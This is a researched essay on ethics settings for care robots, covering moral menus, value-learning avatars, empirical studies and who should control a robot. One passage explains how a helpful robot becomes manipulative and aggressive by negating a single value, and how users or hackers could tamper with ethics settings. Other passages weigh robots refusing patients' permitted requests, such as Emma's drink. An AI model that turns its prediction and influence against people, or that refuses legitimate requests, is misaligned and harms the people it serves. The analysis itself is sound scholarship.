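Users could choose badly from MOBO's menu, since two of its nine rules concern prejudice and threats. These options are harmless in a chatbot that students built to try out an idea, but a patient in a care home might want a robot that agrees with his remarks about foreign nurses while one of them is making his bed. A relative with access to the menu could switch on threats to make a confused woman eat. Leaving both options out would deal with these cases and would barely limit anyone's freedom.

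More capable robots are harder to protect in this way. Alan Winfield, who helped write the British principles, has built robots that predict the consequences of their actions. Each contains a simulation of itself, its surroundings and the people nearby. Before the robot acts, it simulates each available action, scores what would happen to everyone and chooses the action with the best result. It repeats this process as the people move.

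In *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014), Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu tried this with small wheeled robots. One robot had the simulation, and others without it stood in for people heading towards a hole. When one stand-in was in danger, the robot intercepted it. When two were in danger at once, it saved at least one in 19 of 33 trials, and in a few it saved both. In the other 14 trials both fell in, often because the robot kept recalculating and turning from one to the other until it was too late to save either.

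Dieter Vanderelst and Winfield then asked how hard it would be to make a helpful robot harmful. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018) describes a hypothetical shell game in which a person guesses which cup hides the ball, beside a robot that can see through the cups. A helpful robot points to the right cup and stops the player if he reaches for the wrong one. In three experiments with Nao robots, one of which played the human, they built a helpful version, a competitive version that used its knowledge to win for itself, and an aggressive version that steered the player towards losing.

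All three versions had to work out what the player wanted, predict what he would do and influence him. They differed only in how the program calculated one value. If *q* is how good an outcome is for the player, the helpful robot looks for the highest *q* and the aggressive robot looks for the highest −*q*.

Vanderelst and Winfield list adjustable ethics settings among the dangers, because a user or a support engineer could move a robot outside acceptable limits by mistake or on purpose. They don't think fixed rules are enough either, since a dishonest manufacturer could build in bad ones and a hacker could change good ones. They therefore want legislation as well as good engineering.

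How dangerous a slider is depends on what it controls. Changing how Lio says good morning cannot make it an aggressor, so designers can let users adjust settings like this freely. A slider that changed whose interests a robot pursues could be dangerous in a machine that can predict and influence people, even if it had a mild label such as "competitive". Such a slider needs protection against tampering and a limit that the owner cannot move, like the one that the expert's cases impose on Ramanayake and Nallur's robot.

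### Should anyone build moral machines?

Aimee van Wynsberghe, who compared the lifting robots, and the philosopher Scott Robbins would stop much earlier. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), they examine researchers' reasons for building machines with moral reasoning skills: that such machines would prevent harm, win public trust, prevent immoral use, reason better than humans and teach us about human morality. They find none of these convincing. They think machine ethicists bear the burden of proof, and that companies should not sell such machines until somebody has met it.

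They answer the argument from harm by distinguishing safety from moral reasoning. For example, a vacuum cleaner that stops at the top of the stairs prevents injuries without any moral reasoning.

This criticism applies to Winfield's robots, which compare outcomes for people, and to a robot that weighs autonomy against well-being, but hardly to most of the morality menu. LADYBIRD follows a decision tree that people drew, and the moral reasons are in the notes beside the branches, so in Moor's terms it is an implicit ethical agent. If a menu only switches ordinary functions on and off, calling it a "morality" menu overstates what it does, but van Wynsberghe and Robbins would have little reason to forbid it.

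Engineers probably do often turn to moral reasoning when a good safety feature would be enough. But even a plain medicine timer reflects somebody's decision about how to weigh a resident's wishes against her health, and she may have no way to change it.

### Robots that agree with their owners

Another objection to the menu is that it could hold back moral progress. In *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster*, Kenward and Sinclair (2021) argue that machines which make or advise on moral decisions could preserve today's values when better ones are urgently needed. People prefer machines whose judgements match their own, so companies will tend to build machines that reflect prevailing values. People also stop questioning a system that usually seems right, as some have done with autopilots. Moral progress has generally come from minorities who changed other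 people's minds by argument, example or sacrifice, and they can't persuade a machine in these ways.

Kenward and Sinclair compare this with law. Rules written for masters and servants survived in English employment law after they no longer suited modern employers and employees, partly because later rules relied on them. Kenward and Sinclair give only a sufficient condition for progress, to avoid assuming a complete theory of what is right. A change in people's values is progress if it makes catastrophic, large-scale suffering substantially less likely without increasing human rights violations.

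Engineers could give machines better values than the public's, but Kenward and Sinclair argue that the engineers would have no legitimate authority to choose those values. People also tend to resent do-gooders, and might resent a preaching machine even more, although Kenward and Sinclair know of no research that has tested this directly.

A menu avoids some of these difficulties. The owner chooses the values, so she is unlikely to resent her robot vacuum cleaner for sparing insects. People with unusual moral views can act on them without waiting for the majority, and choosing a setting may make some users think about insects for the first time. Kenward and Sinclair also observe that the values people claim are usually more progressive than the values they act on. A man who steps on spiders might still tick the box that spares them. If so, the menu would make his robot behave better than he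 does. That may be an improvement, though it is not what Bendel meant by copying a person's morality.

The objection is stronger for robots that keep people company. If a patient insults a nurse in front of a human carer, the carer may protest or go quiet, and the patient will notice. A robot set to share his opinions gives him no such signal. If he spends most of his day with it, he could lose much of the ordinary disagreement that changes people's minds. This is another reason to leave prejudice off the menu, and also a reason against robots that agree with everything.

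Defaults bring back the problem of legitimacy, because the manufacturer's initial setting will probably affect more ladybirds than all the owners' slider changes combined. The robot could instead ask each owner to choose during setup and again after a year. That would be a small nuisance, but it would keep a forgotten choice from becoming permanent.

### Settings that surprise the people who choose them

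Even someone with good values may not know what a setting will do. For example, an owner who sets LADYBIRD to spare insects may come home to a half-cleaned floor because the robot stopped when it detected a ladybird and nobody was home to receive its alert.

The problem is worse with character traits, because they interact. A resident who wants to be left alone might choose high autonomy, and very low risk because she is careful. In Ramanayake and Nallur's simulation, a robot with these settings never stopped reminding her to take a missed painkiller. Recording the missed dose without reminding her again would have respected her choice, but it carried more risk than the robot's setting allowed. To stop the reminders, she would have had to raise the risk setting, which few people would guess.

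The numbers on such a slider can mislead as well. Ramanayake and Nallur calculate the highest risk that the robot will accept from its risk trait, R, as follows:

(e^(R/4.17) − 1) / 10

At R = 10 the limit is about 1, but at R = 5 it is about 0.23. A user who moves the slider to the middle would probably expect half the maximum but would get less than a quarter.

Some wishes don't match any slider setting. A woman might want the robot to tell her care worker at once if she skips a painkiller, because pain makes her miserable, but prefer to manage her blood-pressure tablets herself. Ramanayake and Nallur acknowledge that their traits can't produce this combination, because a robot protective enough to report the painkiller will be at least as protective about the more important medicine. A separate switch for each medicine would handle her case, but the list of switches would soon become very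 long.

An experimental fan by the designers Simone Rebaudengo and Matthieu Cherubini shows how hard it can be to predict what a moral setting will do. Vice's *A Fat Man and a Skinny Man Are in a Room* reports that the fan treats whom to cool as an ethical dilemma, and that its user can set it to choose as, for instance, a middle-aged, college-educated atheist woman would. Hardly anyone could tell from that description which way the fan will turn.

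The learning robot that Misselhorn proposes would spare people from translating their wishes into settings. Designers can also make the settings easier to understand. When Ramanayake and Nallur's robot bends a rule, it briefly explains which rule it broke, notes that the expert's cases supported this, and says which value benefited. That helps a resident correct a setting after the robot's behaviour has surprised her, but it would be better to show her the effect beforehand, with an example from her own week: "On Tuesday you skipped a painkiller. With this setting, the robot would have reminded you until bedtime." A robot that can predict the consequences of its actions, as Winfield's can, could in principle produce such previews, though only for situations that its simulation covers.

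## A care robot that learns what its user values

Misselhorn proposes a home robot that asks its user what she would want in particular situations and infers from her answers which values matter most to her, instead of relying on expert rules or sliders. Misselhorn calls the system a moral avatar because it should act as an extension of the user's moral character. The robot would bring food and medicine, help its user sit up or move to the living room, and react if she fell. It would often be alone with her, so it would have to decide for itself when to step in and when to leave her in peace.

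### From interviews to a value profile

Work on the avatar starts before anyone builds a robot. In her 2019 paper, Misselhorn wants researchers to interview people who need care and ask which values matter to them in that care. *Value Elicitation for a Socially Assistive Robot Addressing Social Anxiety* (2025) reports a similar exercise for another kind of robot, in which the participants' values included support, accessibility, safety and adaptability. These values are too general to guide a machine, because almost everyone wants safety, for example, and people differ mainly in what they would give up for it.

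The next step is to write scenarios from everyday care in which the values conflict. For example, a robot could constantly monitor its user's health and report it to a hospital, which might protect her but would reduce her privacy. The method comes from experimental philosophy, whose practitioners survey ordinary people about philosophical questions instead of relying on philosophers' intuitions. Programmers then translate the scenarios into a form the robot can process.

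Once the robot is in the home, it presents the scenarios to its user, most simply as text on a screen. She chooses what it should do in each, and from her choices it builds a value profile, a record of which values she cares about and how she ranks them. The robot applies this profile to new situations. Training continues as she uses it, because she can tell it whether it decided well and can override it at any time. The robot also monitors itself, alerts her if something is wrong, and turns itself off if a fault makes it dangerous.

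Choices about particular situations can express wishes that users can't express with sliders. The woman who wanted her robot to report a skipped painkiller, but not a missed blood-pressure tablet, could say so by responding to two scenarios. A profile that only ranked health against autonomy would not record this difference, so the robot would also have to keep her individual answers.

### The values that stay fixed

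A robot could also learn a lot about its user without learning what she values. In 2005 Christopher Cloos proposed the Utilibot, which would track its user's pulse, blood pressure and other vital signs, learn how events in the home affected them, and choose the actions that best promoted her health and well-being. Misselhorn objects that it would collect sensitive medical data without regard for privacy. She also points out that injuring or insulting others might contribute to someone's well-being, and a care robot should ignore wishes to do so.

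A robot that simply satisfied learned preferences would have the same problem. Misselhorn therefore lets the robot learn only how its user specifies and weighs values within a fixed framework. She takes this framework from the capabilities approach of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, which judges people's lives by what they are able to do rather than by the resources they have.

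Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, which Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Health Care, Capabilities, and AI Assistive Technologies*, proposed as criteria for judging care with or without machines:

- living a life of normal length;
- bodily health;
- bodily integrity, including free movement and freedom from violence;
- using one's senses, imagination and thought;
- emotional attachment to people and things;
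- practical reason, which means forming one's own idea of a good life and planning by it;
- affiliation, or living with others and respecting them;
- concern for animals, plants and nature;
- play;
- control over one's environment, including political participation and property.

Nussbaum holds that a life with dignity requires all ten capabilities, each up to a certain threshold. The list could therefore restrict a robot in two ways. It excludes some wishes, since a patient's pleasure in humiliating his nurse is not a capability anyone is entitled to. It could also require the robot to support each capability to a minimum level, however low the user ranks it.

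Misselhorn does not specify these minimums, or what the robot should do when a user's choices would take her below one. This is a serious gap, because the minimums would determine how much a user is free to choose. Coeckelbergh warns that such a list can guide decisions about particular cases but can't settle them. Nussbaum's distinction between fasting and starving would help to fill the gap, since someone who fasts is able to eat and chooses not to, while someone who is starving has no choice. A robot that protected capabilities in this sense would keep food and a telephone within its user's reach, but it would not make her eat or call anyone.

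### Two users who lie still

Misselhorn's main example is a user who has not moved for a long time. She may be asleep, thinking or unconscious, and the robot has to decide how soon and how obtrusively to check on her. Misselhorn gives no times, so the times below are invented.

Suppose two women each lie down on the sofa after lunch. One of them dreads lying helpless after a stroke, and when training her robot she nearly always chose the option that protected her health. After 15 minutes, the robot comes over and asks whether she is all right. If she doesn't answer, it touches her arm, and a minute later it calls her daughter.

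The other woman hates being checked on and chose to be left alone whenever she could. Because of her profile, her robot stays on the far side of the room and waits an hour before it speaks to her. If she doesn't respond, it also calls for help, since a minimum for life and bodily health would presumably require this whatever her ranking. If she has had a stroke, she may get help 45 minutes later than the first woman would. She took that risk knowingly if the scenarios explained it.

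Continued learning could increase that risk without her noticing. Every time the robot wakes her from a nap, she can complain, and it will learn to wait longer. But if it waits too long after a stroke, she may never be able to correct it. Nearly all the feedback would teach the robot to leave her alone, so the design needs a maximum waiting time that ordinary complaints cannot extend.

Settings can also undermine each other. Misselhorn would let a user who cares about privacy keep the robot off the internet. This is reasonable, but unless the robot has another way to reach people, it could not call for help if it found its user unconscious. Nor could it alert anyone if it detected a fault and switched itself off in an empty house. Training should therefore include scenarios about combinations of settings as well as single choices.

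### When the profile no longer fits

Misselhorn restricts the avatar to physically frail people who can still make fundamental decisions about their lives and want to stay at home. She does not intend it for care homes. The robot must also mainly affect the person whose profile it follows, which rules out using an owner's profile to control a self-driving car. As long as the user is competent, the robot should follow the user's values rather than those of relatives. This rule is harder to apply when a relative lives with the user and wants something else.

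These restrictions answer many objections, but a user who meets them when she buys the robot may no longer meet them five years later. According to Respess and colleagues, mild cognitive impairment, a decline in thinking beyond what is normal for someone's age, affects nearly 22 per cent of Americans aged 65 and over. People with this condition can often still make many of their own decisions, but some will get worse. Misselhorn does not explain what should happen to the profile if they do.

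The robot could keep following the old profile, keep learning from what the user now does, or let someone else take over. Philosophers have long disagreed about a similar choice in dementia care. Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that the wishes people express while competent should keep their authority, because those wishes reflect a view of life as a whole. Rebecca Dresser replied that people cannot foresee what living with dementia will be like, and that carers should attend to the person now in front of them.

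Misselhorn's case for personal profiles gives Dresser some support. She says people weigh capabilities differently at different ages, and that younger people find it hard to anticipate how they will see things when they are old. If so, a profile made at 75 is uncertain evidence of what someone wants at 85, even if their mind is still clear. The robot should at least ask them again from time to time.

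A robot may be unable to tell a change of mind from a loss of competence. If a woman who used to welcome reminders begins to refuse her tablets, she may have decided that the side effects are not worth it, or she may no longer understand what the tablets are for. The robot should not diagnose which it is, but if it detects a sharp change in her choices, it can suggest that she talk to her doctor, or it can contact someone she named during training.

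The best arrangement would probably let the user decide in advance who may change her profile when she no longer can, and which wishes that person should respect. For small matters, such as when she gets up or whether the robot talks to her, her present wishes should count even if she is confused. For larger decisions, such as stopping a medicine, someone who knows her should interpret the old profile. She should still be able to make the robot back away, because ignoring her protests when she is frightened would harm her, whatever she had chosen earlier.

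Respess and colleagues want robots for people with cognitive impairment to follow explicit ethical guidance when commands conflict, including guidance on when to dispense medicine that a patient has not asked for. One model they suggest considers a person's character, the action and its likely consequences. Such guidance may be necessary for these patients, but it moves authority from the user back to whoever designs it.

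### Does an avatar make its user more autonomous?

Supporters of care robots often argue that the machines increase autonomy by letting people stay at home. Misselhorn thinks an avatar could protect its user's autonomy better than some relatives and carers, who may be tempted to impose their own moral views. One objection comes from Immanuel Kant's idea of autonomy as the capacity to choose moral principles and act on them. Someone who leaves moral decisions to a machine seems to give up part of this capacity.

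Misselhorn replies that the avatar decides only where its user cannot, that training it exercises the user's moral judgement, and that the user can always correct the result. The point about training is good, since few people consider so carefully what they would give up for their health. It also explains why Misselhorn prefers that the robot ask about values rather than infer them from behaviour. Another reason to ask is that a robot might violate someone's privacy by watching her closely to learn whether she values it.

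Her other two replies don't fit together well. If the user is unconscious, the robot decides something she can't, but she can't override it either. If she is awake and able to override it, she could often have made the decision herself. A better defence is that the profile works like standing instructions, as when someone asks a neighbour to ring if her curtains are still closed at noon. Giving such instructions is a way of exercising autonomy. This defence weakens when the robot has to guess about a situation its user never considered, so it should ask her about serious matters beforehand wherever it can.

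Simply giving her a remote control would not help either. Misselhorn points out that a robot that acted only on its user's commands could not remind her of medicine she had forgotten.

Another objection is that a user's choices may not reflect what is good for her, because people can lower their wishes to fit poverty, oppression or other bad circumstances. Such wishes are called adaptive preferences. Misselhorn mentions old people who feel useless to society and believe they don't deserve certain treatments, or even to live. She would have researchers and ethicists discuss such views with people in focus groups rather than let experts decide for them, and she expects the fixed list of capabilities to help as well.

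The focus groups come too early to solve this. They help researchers choose the values and scenarios, but the buyer later trains the robot at home, perhaps without discussing her answers with anyone. A woman who thinks she is a burden may choose "don't call my daughter" in every scenario, and her profile will look just like that of someone who enjoys her independence. Minimum levels of each capability would protect her from the worst results, but she could still spend years asking for less than she wants. A nurse or friend who went through the answers with her might notice the difference, but could also influence her choices.

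Coeckelbergh raises a more basic doubt about independence as an ideal. One of his criteria for good care in *Artificial agents, good care, and modernity* (2015) is that patients accept some vulnerability and dependence on others. Good care also involves significant human contact and the help of relatives and friends. He argues that modern culture values autonomy so highly that people find it hard to accept that they will sometimes need others to survive. Misselhorn quotes his criticism of people who are "very keen to keep what they see as their autonomy and independence".

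She answers that this patronises people who need care because it doesn't take their wish for self-determination seriously. She adds that nobody should have to use a care robot, and that such robots must not leave people isolated. Coeckelbergh is right that independence is never complete, and a woman with an avatar still depends on the company that maintains it. But a person can accept that she needs help and still want a say in who or what provides it, so the advice to accept dependence, which may be wise, is a poor reason to deny her a robot.

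Coeckelbergh's earlier paper is more favourable to machines. In it, he argues that much human care is already routine and impersonal, and that being treated like a thing by a machine is arguably less degrading than being treated like one by a person. *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots* (2025) instead proposes a separate "ethics of techno-care", because no existing framework deals adequately with the challenges humanoid care robots pose to autonomy.

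A care robot could still leave its user isolated, because it could make visits and calls easier but cannot provide affiliation with other people. Supporters often reply that there are too few carers. The AI researcher Luc Steels, for example, says in DeepSync's *Conscious Machines?* that people might prefer human helpers but there aren't enough of them. Misselhorn doubts that automation is the only answer to this shortage and suggests letting more care workers migrate to the countries that need them. If the shortage leaves someone with no alternative to the robot, she has little real freedom to refuse it.

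### What researchers have built

In 2019 Misselhorn described her proposal as a roadmap that nobody had yet carried out. Researchers have since built some of its parts, though mostly for other purposes and without testing them on frail people at home.

The closest system to its training phase is one that Li, Cao and colleagues tested in *PACE* (2026) using Ameca, a humanoid robot with an expressive face. Ameca interviewed 25 adults aged 21 to 54 for four and a half minutes each. It asked five open questions, such as how they defined success and what behaviour they could not tolerate in a teammate, and followed up when an answer was too brief. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, then turned each interview into a profile of the person's traits, values and motives, with rules for how that person would act in particular situations.

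The researchers then had the language model answer questionnaires as if it were the participant, and compared its answers with the participant's own. The table compares these results with those of a generic assistant with no profile.

| Task | Generic assistant | With the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Social and moral scenarios, same answer | 73% | 95% |
| Social attitudes, same answer | 80% | 88% |
| Choice to cooperate or not in a game | 88% | 84% |

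Only the difference in the first row is statistically significant. It is impressive for such a short interview, but the percentages are consistent with as few as three scenarios per person. The generic assistant was also already right almost three-quarters of the time. The questions were mostly about work and achievement, and a robot can learn little from someone's definition of success about how long to let her lie still. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a short interview may miss changes over weeks or months.

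Their system also lacks anything like Misselhorn's fixed list of values. In one game, players could keep their money or put it into a common pool. Participants whose interviews showed a strong fear of losses had profiles that held on to their money, much as the participants did. Copying such caution may be harmless in a game, but a system that aims only to match its user will copy selfishness or prejudice just as closely.

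A care robot must also act on its user's values once it knows them. In *RobotValues*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) built a test from 8,707 computer-generated pictures of homes, each with several actions a robot could take. In one scene, a woman sits crying beside a spill in the hallway, and the robot can comfort her or clean the slippery floor. They tested ten fairly small AI models that roboticists use to interpret images and plan actions. When left to choose, the models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines, and often neglected privacy.

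The researchers then told the models which value to put first. When this value matched a model's default choice, the model picked a suitable action in 65 to 80 per cent of cases. When the two conflicted, it did so in 13 to 25 per cent, about what random guessing would achieve. Some models probably didn't recognise which action served which value, but even when they did, they chose correctly in less than 30 per cent of the cases where the values conflicted. A robot could therefore have an accurate profile of a user who ranked privacy above safety and still fail to act on it most of the time.

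Further training on such scenes raised one model's accuracy in the conflicting cases from 18 to 78 per cent. Han and colleagues have shown that engineers can reduce the problem considerably, at least in scenes like those the model trained on. But an error rate of 22 per cent is far too high for a robot that has to decide whether to call for help. Another limitation is that language models generated both the scenarios and the labels for the values.

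The European project VALAWAI (Value-Aware Artificial Intelligence) aims more broadly to develop AI that acquires a value system, uses it to judge actions and is aware of its users' values, according to CORDIS's *Value-aware AI for human moral decisions*, a page on the European Commission's research website. The EU contributed about €3.9 million, according to EIC's *VALAWAI*, and the project covers social media and medical protocols as well as robots.

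In *Values in Social Robots*, Abbo and Belpaeme plan robot software with three levels. The lowest runs the sensors and motors, the middle one combines information and controls actions, and the highest supervises the other two and adjusts the robot's behaviour. Language models at the highest level would interpret the situation and could store a user's values as written descriptions. Because a language model's reasoning is hard to verify, Abbo and Belpaeme are also considering a formal model of values. Language models also pick up the values of only part of the population from their training data. The two researchers plan to reduce this bias through further training and carefully written instructions.

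The project's early research on people's values did not focus on frail older people. Its first focus group on home robots consisted of people aged 15 to 29, who saw robots mainly as tools for housework. For *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) drew up a list of concerns and values from the literature and had technology ethicists check it. Misselhorn would start by asking the people who need care.

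According to CORDIS's *Value-Aware Artificial Intelligence*, the project's robot work by March 2025 included six interactions with Furhat, a robot head with a projected face. Furhat could respond to speech and to what its camera saw. In *Multimodal Large Language Models for Real-Time Situated Reasoning*, Abbo, Lenaerts and Belpaeme (2026) then had a wheeled robot act as a vacuum cleaner in a living room. The robot turned on the spot, took ten pictures and sent them to the language model GPT-4o, which decided whether to clean. It put off cleaning while someone watched television, began when the person was only using a phone, and held back near a lively dog.

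These are sensible decisions, but the researchers observed only three situations and did not measure how often the robot decided well. The robot had instructions to respect the homeowner's values, but the model guessed what these were instead of learning them. Someone who wants silence while reading messages would have been annoyed. Abbo and colleagues suggest letting residents add their habits and preferences by voice or text, and running the model locally so that pictures of the home don't leave it.

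Another VALAWAI experiment raises a problem for any robot that keeps learning from its user. In *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues, 2025), 17 people chose which of two words better fitted a set of pictures about values, alongside two Furhat robots that gave their own answers. In a separate task, one robot related pictures to human experience, for instance remarking how wonderful it is to have someone who takes care of you, while the other commented on features such as colour.

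Participants rated the first robot as more loyal, although it was following a script and had no information about their values. They did not clearly prefer its answers, but when both robots disagreed with them, they changed their own answer in about one trial in four. The group was small, and the researchers had deliberately chosen pictures that either word fitted, so participants lost little by changing an answer. But many of the choices in Misselhorn's training scenarios are just as open. If the robot comments on its user's answers, it may record values she picked up from it, so it should collect her choices without offering an opinion.

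## A drink for an alcoholic: when owner and patient want different things

Misselhorn's robot follows the values of the person it serves, but that person may not own it. A hospital may lend a patient a robot, or a daughter may buy one for her father. Whoever paid for the robot may expect a say in what it does. In February 2015 the Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank on robot design and policy, ran an online poll about whether the owner's wishes should count.

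### Emma, Jack and 325 answers

Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) describes the poll's two invented patients. Emma is a 68-year-old alcoholic in poor health whose robot cooks and fetches things for her because she no longer can. Her doctor has advised her to stop drinking. Jack is 42 and severely obese, and a stroke has left him unable to move his right side. His doctor wants him to eat healthily to lower the risk of another stroke. Emma orders her robot to bring her an alcoholic drink, and Jack orders his to bring junk food.

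The robot could belong to the patient, a doctor or hospital, or a worried relative, but the poll compared only two situations, one where the patient owned the robot and one where somebody else did. For each, respondents chose whether the robot should never, sometimes, often or always obey.

The poll received 325 responses. In both stories, more than three-quarters of respondents thought that a robot owned by the patient should obey at least sometimes. Fewer than half thought so when someone else owned it. People who chose "never" for the patient's own robot also chose it for someone else's, so more than a quarter of all respondents must have allowed some obedience from the patient's own robot but none from someone else's. Of those who said the patient's own robot should always obey, almost half said someone else's robot should never obey.

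When asked directly whether the robot's decision should depend on who owns it, respondents split evenly. They weren't necessarily contradicting themselves, since the half who thought ownership mattered may have been the ones who changed their answers.

Anyone who visited the website could take part, so we can't use the poll to estimate what share of the public, let alone of patients, holds these views, and more responses from the same kind of visitor would not have helped. The comparison between owners is more reliable because the same people answered both questions, although asking both may have suggested to them that ownership ought to matter. The stories also leave out how much Emma drinks, whether she is sober when she asks, and whether anyone else could bring her the bottle. The poll is decent evidence that many people have an intuition about ownership, but it doesn't show that the intuition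 is right.

### What buying a robot entitles someone to

The same intuition had appeared in an earlier poll about self-driving cars. Robohub's *Should ownership influence the decision-making of a care robot?* (2015) quotes the reasoning of people who wanted the car to put its passengers first: "I bought the car. It should protect me." This reasoning confuses owning the machine with having authority over one's own body and, in medical cases, with a clinician's duty of care. These are easy to confuse because people usually own the things they use.

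An owner can decide what her machine is for, lend it on conditions and take it back, but owning it gives her no authority over other people. If a son buys his mother a wheelchair, for example, that doesn't give him the right to decide where she goes.

If Emma is competent, her authority over her own body entitles her to drink against medical advice. Normally this only obliges others not to stop her, not to pour the drink. But Emma can't get to the cupboard, so if the robot refuses, she can't get a drink for herself as an able-bodied person could. This makes the robot's refusal closer to interference than a barman's would be.

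A duty of care requires clinicians to protect a patient's health. It may justify a nurse's refusal to bring alcohol, but it doesn't put the nurse in charge of the patient's home. Refusal doesn't always fulfil the duty, because someone who is physically dependent on alcohol can have seizures if she stops suddenly. A robot that cut off Emma's supply without a medical plan could seriously harm her.

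| Who owns the robot | Property in the machine | Emma's authority over her body | Clinician's duty of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emma | The robot brings the drink | The robot brings the drink | Her doctor may warn her but may not reprogram the robot |
| A relative | The relative may rule out carrying alcohol | The robot must not stop her getting a drink some other way | The relative has no such duty, and the doctor may only advise |
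| A hospital | The hospital may limit the robot to agreed tasks | She may send the robot back or refuse treatment | The robot may refuse if staff have a safe plan for her to stop |

Ownership therefore matters, but less than many respondents thought. An owner may refuse to lend the robot for some jobs, but is never entitled to have it hide the bottle. An owner who rules out a job should make sure Emma has another way to get what she wants.

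The case for the robot obeying Jack is even stronger, because one unhealthy meal does little damage and nobody doubts that he means what he asks for. Addiction makes it less clear whether Emma means what she asks for. If she had told the robot while sober to refuse her alcohol in the evenings, it would be following her decision, not the owner's, when it refused.

A robot can also take into account who owns the drink. Robohub's *RO-MAN Roboethics Competition* (2021) describes a design for a robot that fetches things in the home of a single mother, her teenage daughter, the daughter's college-aged boyfriend, a baby and a dog. The robot acts as an extension of the mother. Only the owner of an object may have it delivered, and the robot carries no alcohol while the mother is out. These rules are sensible in a home where one person is clearly in charge, but if Emma's daughter took the mother's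 place, the robot would treat Emma, who is 68, like a teenager.

Some people who ask who owns a robot mainly want to know who sees its data. For *Who Owns The Robot?*, Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues talked to 22 participants in three groups about robots that coach people in mental well-being. Participants in a group of four academics ruled out using a robot whose data their employer could see, though they thought a health-care provider might be different. Emma might mind a hospital's record of every drink she asked for more than an occasional refusal, especially if her insurer could read the record.

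### Louis, his poker and his daughters-in-law

Relatives often have their own interests in what a robot does. *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship* (Jenkins and Draper, 2015) reports on 21 focus groups in Britain, France and the Netherlands, with 123 participants who were older people, professional carers, or relatives and friends who provided care. One story they discussed is about Louis, who is 75 and uses his robot to play online poker. He often falls, usually gets up by himself, and doesn't let the robot tell his family. After one fall he lay on the floor for some time and developed a bladder infection, and his daughters-in-law had to look after him. The family now wants to reprogram the robot to block the poker and report his falls.

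Some of the older people and family carers thought the gambling was Louis's own business, and professionals usually agreed as long as he had the mental capacity to decide. Several professionals suspected the family of protecting its inheritance. Surprisingly, it was older people who defended the family's financial worries, because children have to deal with the consequences if a parent runs up debts.

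Participants also cared about which relative gave the orders. Many thought Louis's sons, not their wives, should deal with him, even though the wives did as much of the caring. When the daughters-in-law took away his walking sticks to make him use a frame, most participants thought they should have asked medical staff first. By these standards, neither paying for the robot nor caring for the patient would be enough to put someone in control of it.

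Jenkins and Draper conclude that carers' interests can sometimes outweigh those of the older person, and that a trivial interest such as playing poker should give way if the family might inherit his debts. But losing an expected inheritance doesn't wrong anyone, and people with money are free to waste it. The daughters-in-law have a much better claim to be told when Louis falls, because they took turns sitting with him when he was ill. They can reasonably say that they will keep helping only if the robot calls them when he can't get up, but they aren't entitled to change its settings without telling him.

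Carers can also come into conflict over alcohol. A relative might give a patient a drink to stop her complaining or help her sleep, and leave a nurse to deal with the damage to her health. If the robot reports this to the nurse, it protects the patient but also spies on the relative. Professional carers also worried about being watched, and one disliked the idea of a machine in the home that somebody could program to act against her.

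Jenkins and Draper think these conflicts create a dilemma for designers. The more settings a robot has, the more people it can suit, but the more easily a domineering relative can take it over. They recommend that everyone involved agree on the terms of use beforehand, and suggest that older people could decide in advance what happens to information about them. One of the poll's respondents similarly suggested that the patient and the doctor should go through the programming together.

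### What care staff want

In an institution, the staff may expect to be in charge. In *Designing for Caregiving*, Stegner and Mutlu (2022) studied seven caregivers in an American senior living community, where some residents were nearly independent and others needed help at all hours. Caregivers often had to leave one resident halfway through a task because another had called. They ranked requests by urgency, putting help with the toilet before bringing iced water, but one pointed out that small things matter enormously to residents.

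Stegner and Mutlu interviewed five of the caregivers about a future robot, and four wanted it to follow a hierarchy of authority. One suggested that a nurse manager program its priorities and that staff check the meals it served against each resident's diet. Another remembered a resident who said she wanted somebody to kill her, a request no robot should carry out.

These are a few employees' opinions about a machine they had never used, and the residents were not interviewed. The examples also call for different treatment. Some residents need thickened drinks because they could choke on ordinary ones, so having staff check their drinks prevents an immediate danger. A low-salt diet lowers a long-term risk, and a competent resident may prefer the salt. A hierarchy that always puts staff above residents would remove that choice.

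Relatives, like employees, may want control over a robot. Stegner and Mutlu also mention a trial in which people with cognitive impairments found a home robot called Hector useful and enjoyable, while their relatives wanted to set it up and control it themselves.

### Choosing a robot's rules by survey

If patients, relatives and staff disagree, a manufacturer could ask many people what a robot should do. Dieter Vanderelst, who had worked with Winfield on helpful and harmful robots, tried this with the case of a patient who refuses her medicine. Vanderelst explained in a call for participants that if people agreed, a robot could be designed to follow their shared ethical view, but if they disagreed widely, users might have to tune their robots first.

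He and a colleague asked people in the United States the question through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and analysed 223 responses. In the scenario, a patient called Annie refuses a medicine that would prevent one of eight conditions, ranging from mildly impaired vision to acute schizophrenia. Respondents saw twelve possible reactions and marked the ones they found permissible. Six concerned her privacy, from doing nothing to texting a list of people chosen by her doctor. The other six concerned her autonomy, from accepting her decision to switching off the television, blocking the doorway, or holding her down to give her the medicine.

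For about half of the combinations of reaction and condition, more than 75 per cent of respondents gave the same answer. The two researchers drew five rules from these areas of agreement:

- always ask the patient again;
- never restrain her;
- always do something if she would otherwise develop acute schizophrenia;
- record the refusal and tell her doctor or someone she trusts if the condition is severe;
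- never restrict her freedom if the condition is less severe.

The Andersons had counted a repeated request as a small violation of autonomy, but these respondents mostly saw nothing wrong with it. They disagreed about whether the robot should tell anyone about a refusal with mild consequences, and about how far it could restrict a patient with a severe illness. They also disagreed about which reactions were the most intrusive. Agreement between their rankings was 0.37 for privacy and 0.64 for autonomy, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

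A survey like this is cheap, and anybody can read the resulting rules. But the median respondent was 34 and few worked in health care, so the results are weak evidence of what people who would live with the robot want. Even 75 per cent agreement leaves up to a quarter of patients with a rule they reject. The method is most convincing for the ban on restraint, which protects patients whatever the majority thinks about their other choices. Where respondents disagreed, the robot's behaviour should probably be a personal setting. *An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making in Robots* supports this, arguing that designers need the user's input in hard moral cases to respect autonomy and informed consent.

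### Alice, Bob and one robot

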